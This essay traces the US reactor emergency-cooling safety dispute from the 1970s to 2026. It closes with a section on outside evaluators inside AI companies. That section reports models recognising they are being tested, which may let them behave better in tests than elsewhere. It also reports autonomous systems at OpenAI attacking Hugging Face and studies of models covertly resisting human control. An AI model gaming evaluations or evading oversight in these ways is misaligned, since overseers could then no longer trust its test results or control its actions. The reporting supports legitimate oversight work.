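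In February 1976 three managers in General Electric's nuclear division, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh, quit together. Time's *The San Jose Three* reported that they planned to work full time for a California ballot measure to curb new reactors. Voters rejected it that June by about two to one. The managers' reasons for resigning went well beyond cooling systems. In his resignation letter, which a New Zealand student newspaper reprinted as *Gregory Minor* (1976), Minor wrote about nuclear weapons, sabotage, waste and the spread of plutonium, as well as major accidents.

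Robert Pollard, an NRC engineer who had managed the agency's review of the third reactor at Indian Point, resigned the same month and joined UCS.

These five knew far more about reactors than most critics did, and people who give up good salaries are usually sincere. Their resignations were evidence of strong conviction, but not of how a reactor behaves. Minor's letter reads as a moral decision about a whole technology. Hocevar's is more useful for judging the cooling dispute because he named a particular method and said what was wrong with it.

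### Putting a number on the risk

By then the argument had moved on to how likely a serious accident was. The AEC had tried to estimate this in the 1960s. A contractor calculated that a major accident would happen no more often than once in 500 years of reactor operation. With a thousand reactors, that could mean two a year. A second method gave odds between one in a hundred million and one in ten million billion. The two answers were at least 200,000 times apart, and the regulatory staff judged them useless.

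Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked the AEC for its unpublished 1965 study of accident consequences. The agency refused but promised him a new study, and in 1972 it hired Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to estimate how likely an accident was and how much harm it could do. After first discussing the project with Rasmussen, Stephen Hanauer wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen himself warned that the final result would lack precision.

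The reactor risk study, WASH-1400, employed more than fifty AEC staff and contractors (Bartel 2016, *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*). Analysts started with an event such as a broken pipe and worked out what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. For each system, they drew a "fault tree", a diagram that traces a failure back to the pumps, valves and power supplies that could cause it. They then estimated how often each part would fail and combined the figures.

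But parts may not fail independently. Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, and each fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps fail together once in 10,000 attempts. If a fire or wiring mistake also disables both pumps once in every 1,000 attempts, the chance of losing both rises to about 1.1 in 1,000, eleven times as high, even though the pumps are just as well made.

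In March 1975, a technician checking for air leaks with a lighted candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation on some electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and came close to disabling one reactor's safety equipment.

Rasmussen's team published a draft in 1974. The physicist Frank von Hippel, summarising it for Udall's subcommittee, said the draft implied about a 10 per cent chance of a meltdown within a decade in a country with a hundred reactors. That is roughly one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years. The team still thought the danger to the public was small compared with other risks people accept, because it expected most meltdowns to do limited harm outside the plant.

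### Four hundred times higher

In November 1974 UCS and the Sierra Club replied that the risk of an accident in the early 1980s would be over 400 times greater than the AEC's study predicted. Kendall wrote their review with Sidney Moglewer, an analyst at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. Gruss's news report on the review gives their general reasons but not the arithmetic behind the figure. The gap may be less extreme than it sounds, because risk combines probability and harm, and raising each by a factor of twenty would make the risk 400 times greater.

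James MacKenzie, by then chairman of UCS, blamed the difference on the study's techniques, which he said had failed to predict accidents in the aerospace industry. He had a point. Bartel writes that NASA adopted fault trees in the 1960s, found that the numbers had large uncertainties, and began to back away from the method at about the time the nuclear industry took it up. Engineers had found fault trees useful for comparing designs, but Rasmussen was using them for the much more ambitious task of producing an absolute risk figure for the whole country.

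But if the method was too unreliable to show that the risk was low, it was also a poor basis for calculating that the risk was 400 times higher. UCS had made the same kind of leap in its July 1971 report. The physicist David Inglis, who contributed to the review, also claimed that UCS was closer to the truth because the AEC's authors earned their living from nuclear power. Their interest in the answer is a reason to check their work, but it doesn't show where their work went wrong.

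UCS had a stronger case against how the AEC presented the study. According to the review, whenever officials summarised it for the public, the "restrictions, limitations and uncertainties have all dwindled and vanished".

The final version of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) came with a separate executive summary for general readers. In its press release, the NRC said that someone living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident. Few people who read that figure would have guessed that, according to the same study, a meltdown somewhere in the country within ten years was quite possible. The study team did publish an appendix, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Analysis of Comments on the Draft WASH-1400 Report* (1975), and the press release said the team had carefully considered all the comments, which ran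 to more than 1,800 pages.

### The NRC takes it back

Udall was not convinced and wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, especially over the executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Its seven members included von Hippel, who had criticised the industry, as well as Kouts and a representative of the utilities' research institute, so neither side could easily dismiss its findings.

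The group reported in September 1978. The commissioners accepted its conclusions in a policy statement of 18 January 1979, which an NRC staff lawyer, Stephen Lewis (1979), sent to the parties in a Kansas licensing case. The review group had found that:

- the executive summary was a poor description of the study and made reactors look safer, compared with other risks, than the study justified;
- the study's authors had evaded or failed to acknowledge some good criticisms of the draft;
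- the true uncertainty in the accident probabilities was much larger than the study stated, partly because of thin data and partly because nobody could put a number on failures with a shared cause.

The commissioners withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said they no longer considered the study's figure for overall accident risk reliable. UCS deserves credit for making much the same complaint about missing uncertainties more than four years earlier.

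The review did not support the figure of 400, however. The group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, which supported UCS's argument about how little was known but left the size of the risk unsettled. The group also praised the method as the best available where good data existed, and the commissioners endorsed wider use of it.

The immediate effect on reactors was slight. The NRC's staff searched for decisions that had relied on the study and found only three matters to reconsider: a review of a proposed breeder reactor, a safety goal for reactors that fail to shut down, and the reliability of backup electrical supplies. They admitted, however, that most of the agency's letters on the subject had not properly explained the uncertainties.

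### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the policy statement, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water poured out. The operators could not tell clearly from the control panel what was happening. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators believed the reactor already had too much water and cut the flow to a trickle. By the time experts understood that this was a loss-of-coolant accident and flooded the core, about half of it had melted.

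After the accident at Three Mile Island, nobody could treat a meltdown at a commercial plant as only a theoretical possibility. The accident also made the regulators' priorities look badly chosen. They had spent years studying the sudden break of the largest pipe, but the accident came from a stuck valve and a misunderstanding. General Electric had argued in the 1960s that the AEC was overlooking small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents. In 1975 a committee of physicists criticised the licensing process for studying a few stylised accidents in too much detail while neglecting others, according to a summary of its report by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1975). The reactor risk study's reputation recovered after the accident because Rasmussen's team had identified some of the weaknesses that led to it. The NRC had been right to disown the study's summary, but the analysis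 itself was more useful than many critics had allowed.

The accident is much less useful for judging which side had the better estimate of risk. American commercial reactors had run for some 400 reactor-years by then. At one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years, the chance of a meltdown in that time was about 4 per cent, so the accident was unlikely on Rasmussen's figures but not implausible. If all of UCS's factor of 400 had applied to the chance of a meltdown, the country should already have had about sixteen. UCS could reply that part of its factor was for the harm each accident would do. But Three Mile Island did not support a high estimate of harm either, because little radioactivity escaped. The containment building held even though hot cladding had reacted with steam to make hydrogen, some of which burned inside. The building was a large "dry" containment, the kind Hanauer had preferred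 in 1972, and a smaller one might have had more trouble.

The accident also did not confirm UCS's July 1971 claim that emergency cooling was likely to fail. The emergency cooling equipment at Three Mile Island worked until operators turned it down. No large pipe broke, so the accident could not show whether emergency water would reach the core after such a break.

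## What later experiments showed about the dispute

On 9 December 1978, less than four months before the Three Mile Island accident, engineers in Idaho ran the experiment that the AEC had been promising since the 1960s. They opened valves on LOFT, a small test reactor, to let its cooling water escape as if the largest pipe had broken in two. The emergency system then refilled the reactor. In this test and later ones, the fuel stayed well below the limit of 2,200°F (1,204°C), which is strong evidence against UCS's July 1971 claim that such systems were likely to fail. UCS was right, however, that nobody had shown by 1971 that they would work.

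### A reactor built to lose its water

*Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) describes how LOFT's designers made a small reactor imitate a large one by shrinking the volumes of the vessel and pipes in proportion to power. LOFT could produce 50 megawatts of heat and a commercial reactor about 3,000, so the ratio was roughly one to sixty. If heat and water shrink together, the events of an accident should happen in the same order and at about the same pace as in a full-sized plant.

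LOFT used one working loop, with a steam generator and two pumps, to represent the three undamaged loops of a four-loop plant. A second loop had dummy equipment and ended in the fast-acting valves, which emptied into a tank that simulated the pressure inside a containment building. LOFT had 1,300 uranium fuel rods instead of semiscale's electric heaters. From the second nuclear test on, its hottest rod produced at least as much heat per metre as the hottest at Zion, a commercial plant in Illinois, but its core was less than half as tall as Zion's.

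Sources give different totals for the number of tests LOFT ran. *Seventies*, an online history of reactor safety, puts the total at 43 by the end of 1982. Modro and colleagues count 44 by July 1985. At least four tests took place between those dates, so the two sources must have counted differently. Only six were large-break tests with a nuclear core. After Three Mile Island, the programme turned to small leaks and other mishaps.

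### What happened when the pipe broke

For the first test, L2-2, the engineers ran the reactor at half power and left the main pumps on. *Analysis of LOFT Loss-of-Coolant Experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* (Leach and Linebarger, 1979) reports that the programs correctly predicted an early rise in cladding temperature but not the cooling that followed. About eight seconds after the break, before any emergency water had arrived, the whole core had cooled to the temperature of the boiling water around it.

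The cause was a change in the flow through the break. For three or four seconds, water left through the broken pipe faster than the pumps could replace it. Then hotter water reached the break and began to flash into steam, so less mass escaped each second. The pumps were still pushing cooler water in through the undamaged loop, so more water now entered the vessel than left it, and the surplus surged up through the core.

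The engineers then made the tests harder. To prevent the early cooling in L2-5, they disconnected the pumps from the heavy flywheels that normally keep them turning after the power fails. In LP-LB-1 they did this at nearly full power and followed British licensing assumptions, which allowed only 70 per cent of the tank water and half the pumped water used in a similar test under American assumptions.

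| Test | Power, and main pumps | Calculated peak | Measured peak | Margin below 2,200°F | Core reflooded or cooled by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2-2, December 1978 | 25 megawatts, running | Too high | 961°F (516°C) | 1,240°F | 55 seconds |
| L2-3, May 1979 | 36 megawatts, running | About 1,310°F, recalculated afterwards | 1,186°F (641°C) | 1,010°F | 55 seconds |
| L2-5, June 1982 | 36 megawatts, stopped early | 1,488°F, predicted | 1,479°F (804°C) | 720°F | 65 seconds |
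| LP-LB-1, 1983–84 | 49 megawatts, stopped early | About 1,700°F, recalculated afterwards | 1,810°F (988°C) | 390°F | 72 seconds |

The low peak temperatures in the first two tests are weak evidence about emergency cooling, because the cladding was hottest about five seconds after the break and emergency water did not start flowing until twelve seconds or later. L2-5 is better evidence because, without the early surge, the fuel kept heating until about 30 seconds after the break, and the emergency water then cooled it.

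The LOFT result that bears most directly on the semiscale tests is that only a small part of the emergency water ran out through the break. Modro and colleagues conclude that this kind of loss "is not of concern". Hot vessel walls, which were also a problem in small models, delayed LOFT's water by two seconds at most.

The measured temperatures need a small upward correction. The engineers had attached sensors to the outside of the fuel rods, and the extra metal helped carry heat away, so the measured peaks are somewhat lower than those of bare rods. Specialists had not agreed on the size of the correction by 1989, but it would have to be several hundred degrees to bring even the hottest test up to the limit.

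LOFT gave less evidence about swollen fuel tubes, the subject of UCS's best technical argument. In most tests the rods had no internal gas pressure to make them swell. In one test, run near American licensing limits, the engineers pressurised the central fuel rods, and none burst. In another, they held back the emergency water until some tubes had swollen and burst, and a fairly small amount of water still cooled the core. But only 24 of the 1,300 rods were meant to burst, so the test could not show what would happen if tubes burst throughout a large core.

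### The programs were wrong in a mostly safe direction

Dr Rosen had been right to doubt that the computer programs could predict what would happen in a large cold-leg break. LOFT's valves simulated such a break, and the programs failed to predict the most important event of the first test, L2-2, which was an early cooling. Leach and Linebarger describe how engineers adjusted their model until it reproduced that cooling, then used it to predict test L2-3, where it missed the cooling again.

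The near-perfect prediction for L2-5 was partly luck, since the program predicted the peak much too early and missed some cooling from above. As late as 1989, Modro and colleagues found that the programs calculated the flow of water fairly well but miscalculated the cladding temperature during blowdown.

Semiscale had surprised engineers in the other direction, because water left when they expected it to stay. Together, the two results support Rosen's view that nobody should have trusted these calculations to describe an accident. They also support the regulatory staff, whose pessimistic assumptions were more than enough for the breaks that LOFT imitated. LP-LB-1 is a reason not to relax those assumptions too far. A realistic recalculation, without the full set of pessimistic assumptions the AEC required, gave a peak temperature about 110°F lower than the real one.

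Leach and Linebarger also applied their model to Zion and calculated temperatures similar to LOFT's. They took this as a sign that LOFT represented a large plant well and that the AEC's required method was more conservative than anyone had thought. The comparison is encouraging but partly circular, because the Zion figures came from a program that had just failed to predict the results of test L2-3.

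### Two claims about emergency cooling

The claim that emergency systems were "likely to fail" was wrong, at least for pressurised-water reactors with fairly fresh fuel. LOFT was one small facility with a short core, but its emergency system worked in every large-break test, including those with reduced equipment. LOFT could not show whether the claim was also wrong for boiling-water reactors such as Pilgrim, the plant UCS was contesting, though nothing in its results suggests that those reactors were worse.

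UCS's other claim, that nobody had shown the systems would work, does not depend on the test results. The regulators were right that the margin was ample, but they could not have known this in 1971 the way people did after 1982.

It doesn't follow that the AEC should have stopped licensing reactors. If it had accepted UCS's moratorium and waited for LOFT, it would have issued no operating licences for more than seven years, and then learned that the systems worked. UCS could answer that LOFT took so long because licensing didn't depend on it, and that a licensing freeze would have brought in the money and engineers very quickly. That is plausible, since Seaborg asked for emergency research funds within weeks of the semiscale story reaching the newspapers.

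### The change of 1988

Leach and Linebarger's results went to the NRC's licensing staff in 1979. Over the following years, according to *Seventies*, the agency used LOFT to check its more realistic programs and to measure how cautious the 1973 method had been. In 1988 it amended the rule so that owners could either keep using the pessimistic assumptions in Appendix K or make a "best-estimate" calculation, which aims to predict what would really happen. Those who chose the second option had to estimate the uncertainty in the answer and show a high probability of staying within the limits, which the amendment left unchanged.

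LOFT mattered because a realistic calculation is useful only if it can be checked against experiment, and LOFT was the only complete reactor system with a nuclear core that had been through a large break. The amendment also dealt with CNI's old complaint that nobody had quantified the safety margin, because owners who wanted to drop the pessimistic assumptions now had to do roughly that.

Reactor owners had a reason to want realistic calculations, which usually give a lower temperature and can let an owner run the hottest fuel harder. Some of the margin that LOFT revealed may therefore have gone into producing more electricity.

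### Hydrogen in the cladding

The 1973 limits on brittleness held up well for new fuel. Hache and Chung describe Japanese tests from the early 1980s in which experimenters clamped hot tubes at both ends, so that they could not shrink freely, and then quenched them. Even then, the limit of 17 per cent oxidation seemed adequate. In another experiment a rod broke up at about 16 per cent oxidation, but it had reached roughly 1,330°C, far above the temperature limit.

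The AEC had based its limits on tubes that had never been inside a reactor, and used fuel behaved differently. By the mid-1990s, companies were getting twice as much energy from each tonne of fuel as regulators had expected when they wrote the rule. In normal operation, hot water slowly corrodes the cladding and releases hydrogen, some of which soaks into the metal. In an accident, oxygen makes the cladding brittle. Sheron, the NRC's research director, reported in *Technical Basis for Revision of Embrittlement Criteria in 10 CFR 50.46* (2008) that the absorbed hydrogen makes this happen much sooner.

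Experimenters at Argonne National Laboratory heated one type of Zircaloy cladding in steam at about 2,200°F. New tubes became brittle at around 16 per cent oxidation, and heavily used ones at around 8 per cent. Both figures come from the Cathcart-Pawel equation, so they are not directly comparable with the rule's 17 per cent, which assumes Baker-Just. A rough conversion is possible because oxidation in both equations grows with the square root of time. For a tube with a wall 0.635 mm thick and steam on both sides:

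| Condition | Time at 2,200°F |
|---|---|
| New tube turns brittle | About 300 seconds |
| Tube reaches the rule's 17 per cent limit | About 200 seconds |
| Heavily used tube turns brittle | About 75 seconds |

The limit protects a new tube with time to spare, but a heavily used tube could be brittle for two minutes before the calculation reached 17 per cent. However, used fuel generally produces less heat and may never get so hot. Sheron mentions this possibility but says the experiments could not show how far it would offset the effect of the hydrogen.

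The researchers found other gaps in the rule. In heavily used fuel, the pellets bond to the tube and supply oxygen from the inside, so even an unburst tube can turn brittle from both sides. If cladding stays moderately hot for tens of minutes, as it might after a small leak, its protective oxide can break down and let in more hydrogen. Where a tube bursts, the metal just above and below the swelling absorbs so much hydrogen that no reasonable oxidation limit would keep it ductile, so the rule could not ensure the ductility the commissioners had wanted at those spots. Sheron thought this was tolerable because the brittle section is only a few inches long and a broken rod would still hold most of its pellets.

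He saw no reason to change the 2,200°F limit but recommended new oxidation limits based on the cladding's hydrogen content. Ten years earlier, the NRC had advised owners, as a stopgap, to subtract the corrosion that occurred during normal operation from the 17 per cent limit, but it had no direct data to support this advice.

### Fuel that crumbles

Sheron's reassurance about broken rods depends on the pellets staying in one piece. After long use, pellets can crack into small fragments during an accident, slump into the swollen part of the tube, and spill out if it bursts. The loose fuel might then collect where water cannot cool it properly. The 1973 limits on temperature and oxidation do not address this directly because they apply to the tube, not the fuel inside it.

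Ralph Meyer, whom Sheron's memorandum lists as the contact for the hydrogen research, petitioned the NRC in August 2022 to abolish both limits and instead restrict the number of rods that could burst, to 1 per cent of those in the core after a small break and 10 per cent after a large one. He said Germany already required this. An advantage of his proposal was that it addressed bursting, which lets fuel escape, but he conceded that the percentages rested on engineering judgement and that research should refine them.

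The NRC refused the petition in July 2025. It had received twelve comments, according to its *Licensing Safety Analysis for Loss-of-Coolant Accidents* (2025). Eight came from Meyer, and the other four, all opposed, came from two fuel manufacturers, a reactor owners' group and the industry's trade association. The agency said it preferred a "risk-informed" approach, which takes account of how likely an accident is. It also said it had reasonable assurance that any spilled fuel would not prevent cooling on a large scale at the levels of fuel use it currently allowed.

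That may well be right, but it resembles the AEC's position in 1971, because an agency is again judging the margin sufficient while a specialist disagrees. The evidence also has a familiar weakness. In *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution Toward Fuel Fragmentation*, a study from Idaho National Laboratory, Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues (2026) point out that most experiments on heavily used fuel heated it at 5°C a second. Researchers had inherited that rate from early work on brittleness, and it does not match a real accident. The results may therefore not apply to every accident, and they could overstate or understate the danger. The question is becoming more pressing because companies want to keep fuel in reactors even longer.

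Armstrong and colleagues also defend the part of the rule that UCS had called vague. They say the AEC's real aim was a core that water could still cool, and that the agency used the numerical limits as stand-ins for this aim but also stated it separately to guard against unforeseen failures. Fuel fragmentation is one such failure, and a numerical limit chosen in 1973 to satisfy UCS would probably not have covered it.

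### Where the rule stands

The NRC tried to put the hydrogen research into law. Its *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed replacing the 17 per cent limit with limits on temperature and time, set by measuring when each type of cladding turns brittle. Reactor owners would also have had to account for oxygen from inside the tube and for the breakdown of the protective oxide. The agency estimated the cost at $35 million. It wrote that the change would maintain the level of protection it "previously thought would be achieved by the current rule", thereby admitting that the current rule fell short.

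The staff sent the commissioners a final draft in March 2016. The commissioners returned it without adopting it in April 2024, sixteen years after Sheron had called the research sufficient. The AEC had completed the 1972–73 hearing in less than two years.

The NRC had meanwhile been studying how likely accidents were, a question the board had kept out of the main phase of that hearing. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Changes to Loss-of-Coolant Accident Technical Requirements* (2009) proposed letting owners choose an analysis method that took risk into account. Considering likelihood now favours the industry more than its critics, because the large pipe break at the centre of the 1973 rule is also very improbable.

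In 2022 the commissioners told the staff to consider fuel fragmentation in a rule on more highly enriched fuel. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) shows that the agency has since merged that rule into a general rewriting of its reactor regulations, under a presidential order to speed up licensing. It issued the proposal on 1 July 2026. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes 553 pages that combine 17 separate changes, affecting parts of the regulations that include the one with the emergency cooling rule. Emergency cooling, which took up 122 days of hearings in 1972, is now one of many subjects in a single proposal, along with siting, licence renewal and decommissioning.

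The agency had planned to publish the final version on 23 November 2026, but the proposal came out more than two months late. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) reported that the first major change to the reactor regulations completed under the order was a different one, about using government test data in licence applications. The limits of 2,200°F and 17 per cent were then still in force, almost 53 years after the AEC adopted them.

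## How AI safety researchers get evidence from inside companies

UCS built its case on failed experiments, the AEC's internal papers and the doubts of experts who worked for the agency or its laboratories. Outside researchers who question AI companies in late 2026 look for the same kinds of evidence. They can run far more tests than UCS could, because anyone can experiment on an AI model once a company has released it, but they need the company's consent for almost everything else. Because the AEC was a government agency, critics could sue it for its records and, in 1972, question its witnesses at a public hearing. AI companies are private, and outsiders have no general right to see their files or interview their staff.

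### What outsiders can test

A researcher who doubts a company's claim about a released model can open an account, run hundreds of small variations of a request, and publish the results so that others can repeat the test. A physicist at MIT could not test a reactor this way, because it would have meant breaking the main pipe to see what the water did.

The company keeps some control because it can close the account of anyone who breaks its terms of use, and safety tests often look like abuse. To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, for example, a researcher has to ask it to. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test models in good faith and report problems responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. They suggested letting universities or other independent bodies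 help decide who qualified, so that a company could not simply exclude its critics. This would help researchers who have no agreement with a company, but it would not give them access to the most capable models, which the leading companies have not released.

Companies have partly dealt with this by inviting chosen groups to test models shortly before release. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company began doing this with GPT-4, released in 2023. Outside groups later tested, among other things, how long GPT-5 could work unaided, whether it would deceive or evade its overseers, and how useful it was for hacking and planning laboratory work.

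Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, thinks this is not enough. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, so the worst harm could come before any outsider sees the model. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and what its staff do when something looks wrong, which testing the model alone can't reveal. The operators' mistake at Three Mile Island was a danger of this kind. Apollo cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and writes that the problem arose much too early in development for a test of the finished model to catch it.

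Models may also recognise that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), it reported that in 96 per cent of cases the model considered that it might be in such a test.

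When a model suspects it is being tested, the test can't show whether it would behave the same way elsewhere, so a clean result is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model would misbehave in real use. If a model that would misbehave recognised every test and behaved well in all of them, a perfect score would leave the chance at 10 per cent. If it failed to recognise 4 per cent of tests and misbehaved in each of those, one clean test would lower the chance only to 9.6 per cent, though a hundred would lower it to about 0.2 per cent. The 0.2 per cent figure assumes that the tests are independent. They probably aren't, because a clue that gives away one test is likely to appear in others written by the same people.

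The semiscale tests were also unrealistic, but the engineers could list how their scale model differed from a power plant, and measuring the water did not make it behave differently. An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test. Testers can partly avoid this problem by studying what the model did in ordinary use, but only the company has most of those records.

### METR inside Anthropic

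METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced models, has the deepest known access to an AI company of any outside group. It had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and one review shows why it needed to see more. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant automated tests could not settle the question because the model had already done too well on them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. An outsider can do little with such a survey without knowing who answered it and how much they disagreed.

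In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that METR had begun to receive it. Anthropic reasons that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people, so it lets outsiders read the material and publish their conclusions.

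Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can make METR remove information in certain predefined categories, and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

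These terms got a serious test in METR's assessment, published on 5 November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The subject matters because a company whose models help to build better models might improve them faster than anyone can check them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work.

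METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Some of the supporting numbers are public. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

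Those figures leave a lot of room for disagreement, and most of the evidence that would best narrow it is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could still state its overall conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's own findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore have a rough idea of what they are missing, which UCS did not have in 1971. But they cannot judge whether METR read the missing evidence correctly, and METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

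METR's access revealed that Anthropic expressed more doubt privately than it did publicly. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The private version, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. The public statement was defensible, but it left out most of the doubt, much as Harold Price's assurances about emergency cooling had in 1971.

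METR also disagreed with Anthropic about a warning sign, which suggests that it was not just trying to please the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask about the redactions. White (2026) replied for the company a week later, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White said the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to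 verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

There is a decent safety argument for the redactions. If Anthropic has found faster ways to build powerful AI, publishing them could make the problem METR was studying worse. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and an outsider can't tell how much of the text was removed for each reason.

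At the 1972 hearing, CNI received too many papers too late, but anyone could read a memorandum once it was on the record and judge whether the critics had quoted it fairly. METR has probably seen more sensitive material than CNI did, but the public has to trust METR's account of much of it. Primack and von Hippel's warning about unnamed experts applies only in part. METR is named and has a reputation to lose, but many of the facts are still not public.

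### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Amodei's promise in September. On 16 November the company named four "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR; Apollo Research; Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

Apollo Research is looking for signs that models might covertly resist human control. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four questions: whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in OpenAI's own use of the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR is to examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run and can study saved versions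 of the model and the records of OpenAI's monitors. Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar faults.

Goodfire's work is somewhat different, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that it looks a lot like contract work. Such work may be very useful to OpenAI, but it provides little outside check on the company.

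The published terms vary considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | A handful of models, at least one of them unreleased; selected tests and past transcripts |
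| Redactions | Anthropic can require them within set categories | OpenAI can request them, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for non-public information |
| May explain what is missing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Further limit on publishing | None announced | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about unreleased models |

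The ban on publishing results about unreleased models is a serious restriction, since nobody else can test those models. Transluce can at least give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes over access or redactions to the same committee. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* adds that Transluce will report publicly which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. This is a good rule because it gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse requests, even if nobody can overturn a refusal.

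Critics think the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow access and cannot read Slack, the messaging system employees use (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Transluce itself writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but also reads them as a retreat from Altman's promise.

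OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027. A pilot is a sensible way to begin, and six weeks may be enough to find out whether a company's tests are any good, but it is much too short to find out how the company behaves when a safety result threatens a product launch.

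### Evaluators who work by invitation

Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The comparison fits METR's on-site access better than its authority, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank cannot send them away for asking questions it dislikes.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, it is too close to Anthropic, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

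The objection about authority is right. The one about social ties is a reason to read METR's work carefully, but METR disagreed with Anthropic over the warning threshold, which suggests that friendship doesn't decide its conclusions. Friendship might still influence which questions an evaluator asks, and a published report would not show that. UCS, by contrast, was so independent that it misjudged how much the regulators already knew.

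Evaluators can also depend on companies financially. METR runs on donations and discloses that AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing and must approve the staff who take part. Under Anthropic's standard, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded evaluator cannot fully meet the operational requirement, because its work stops if the company withdraws access.

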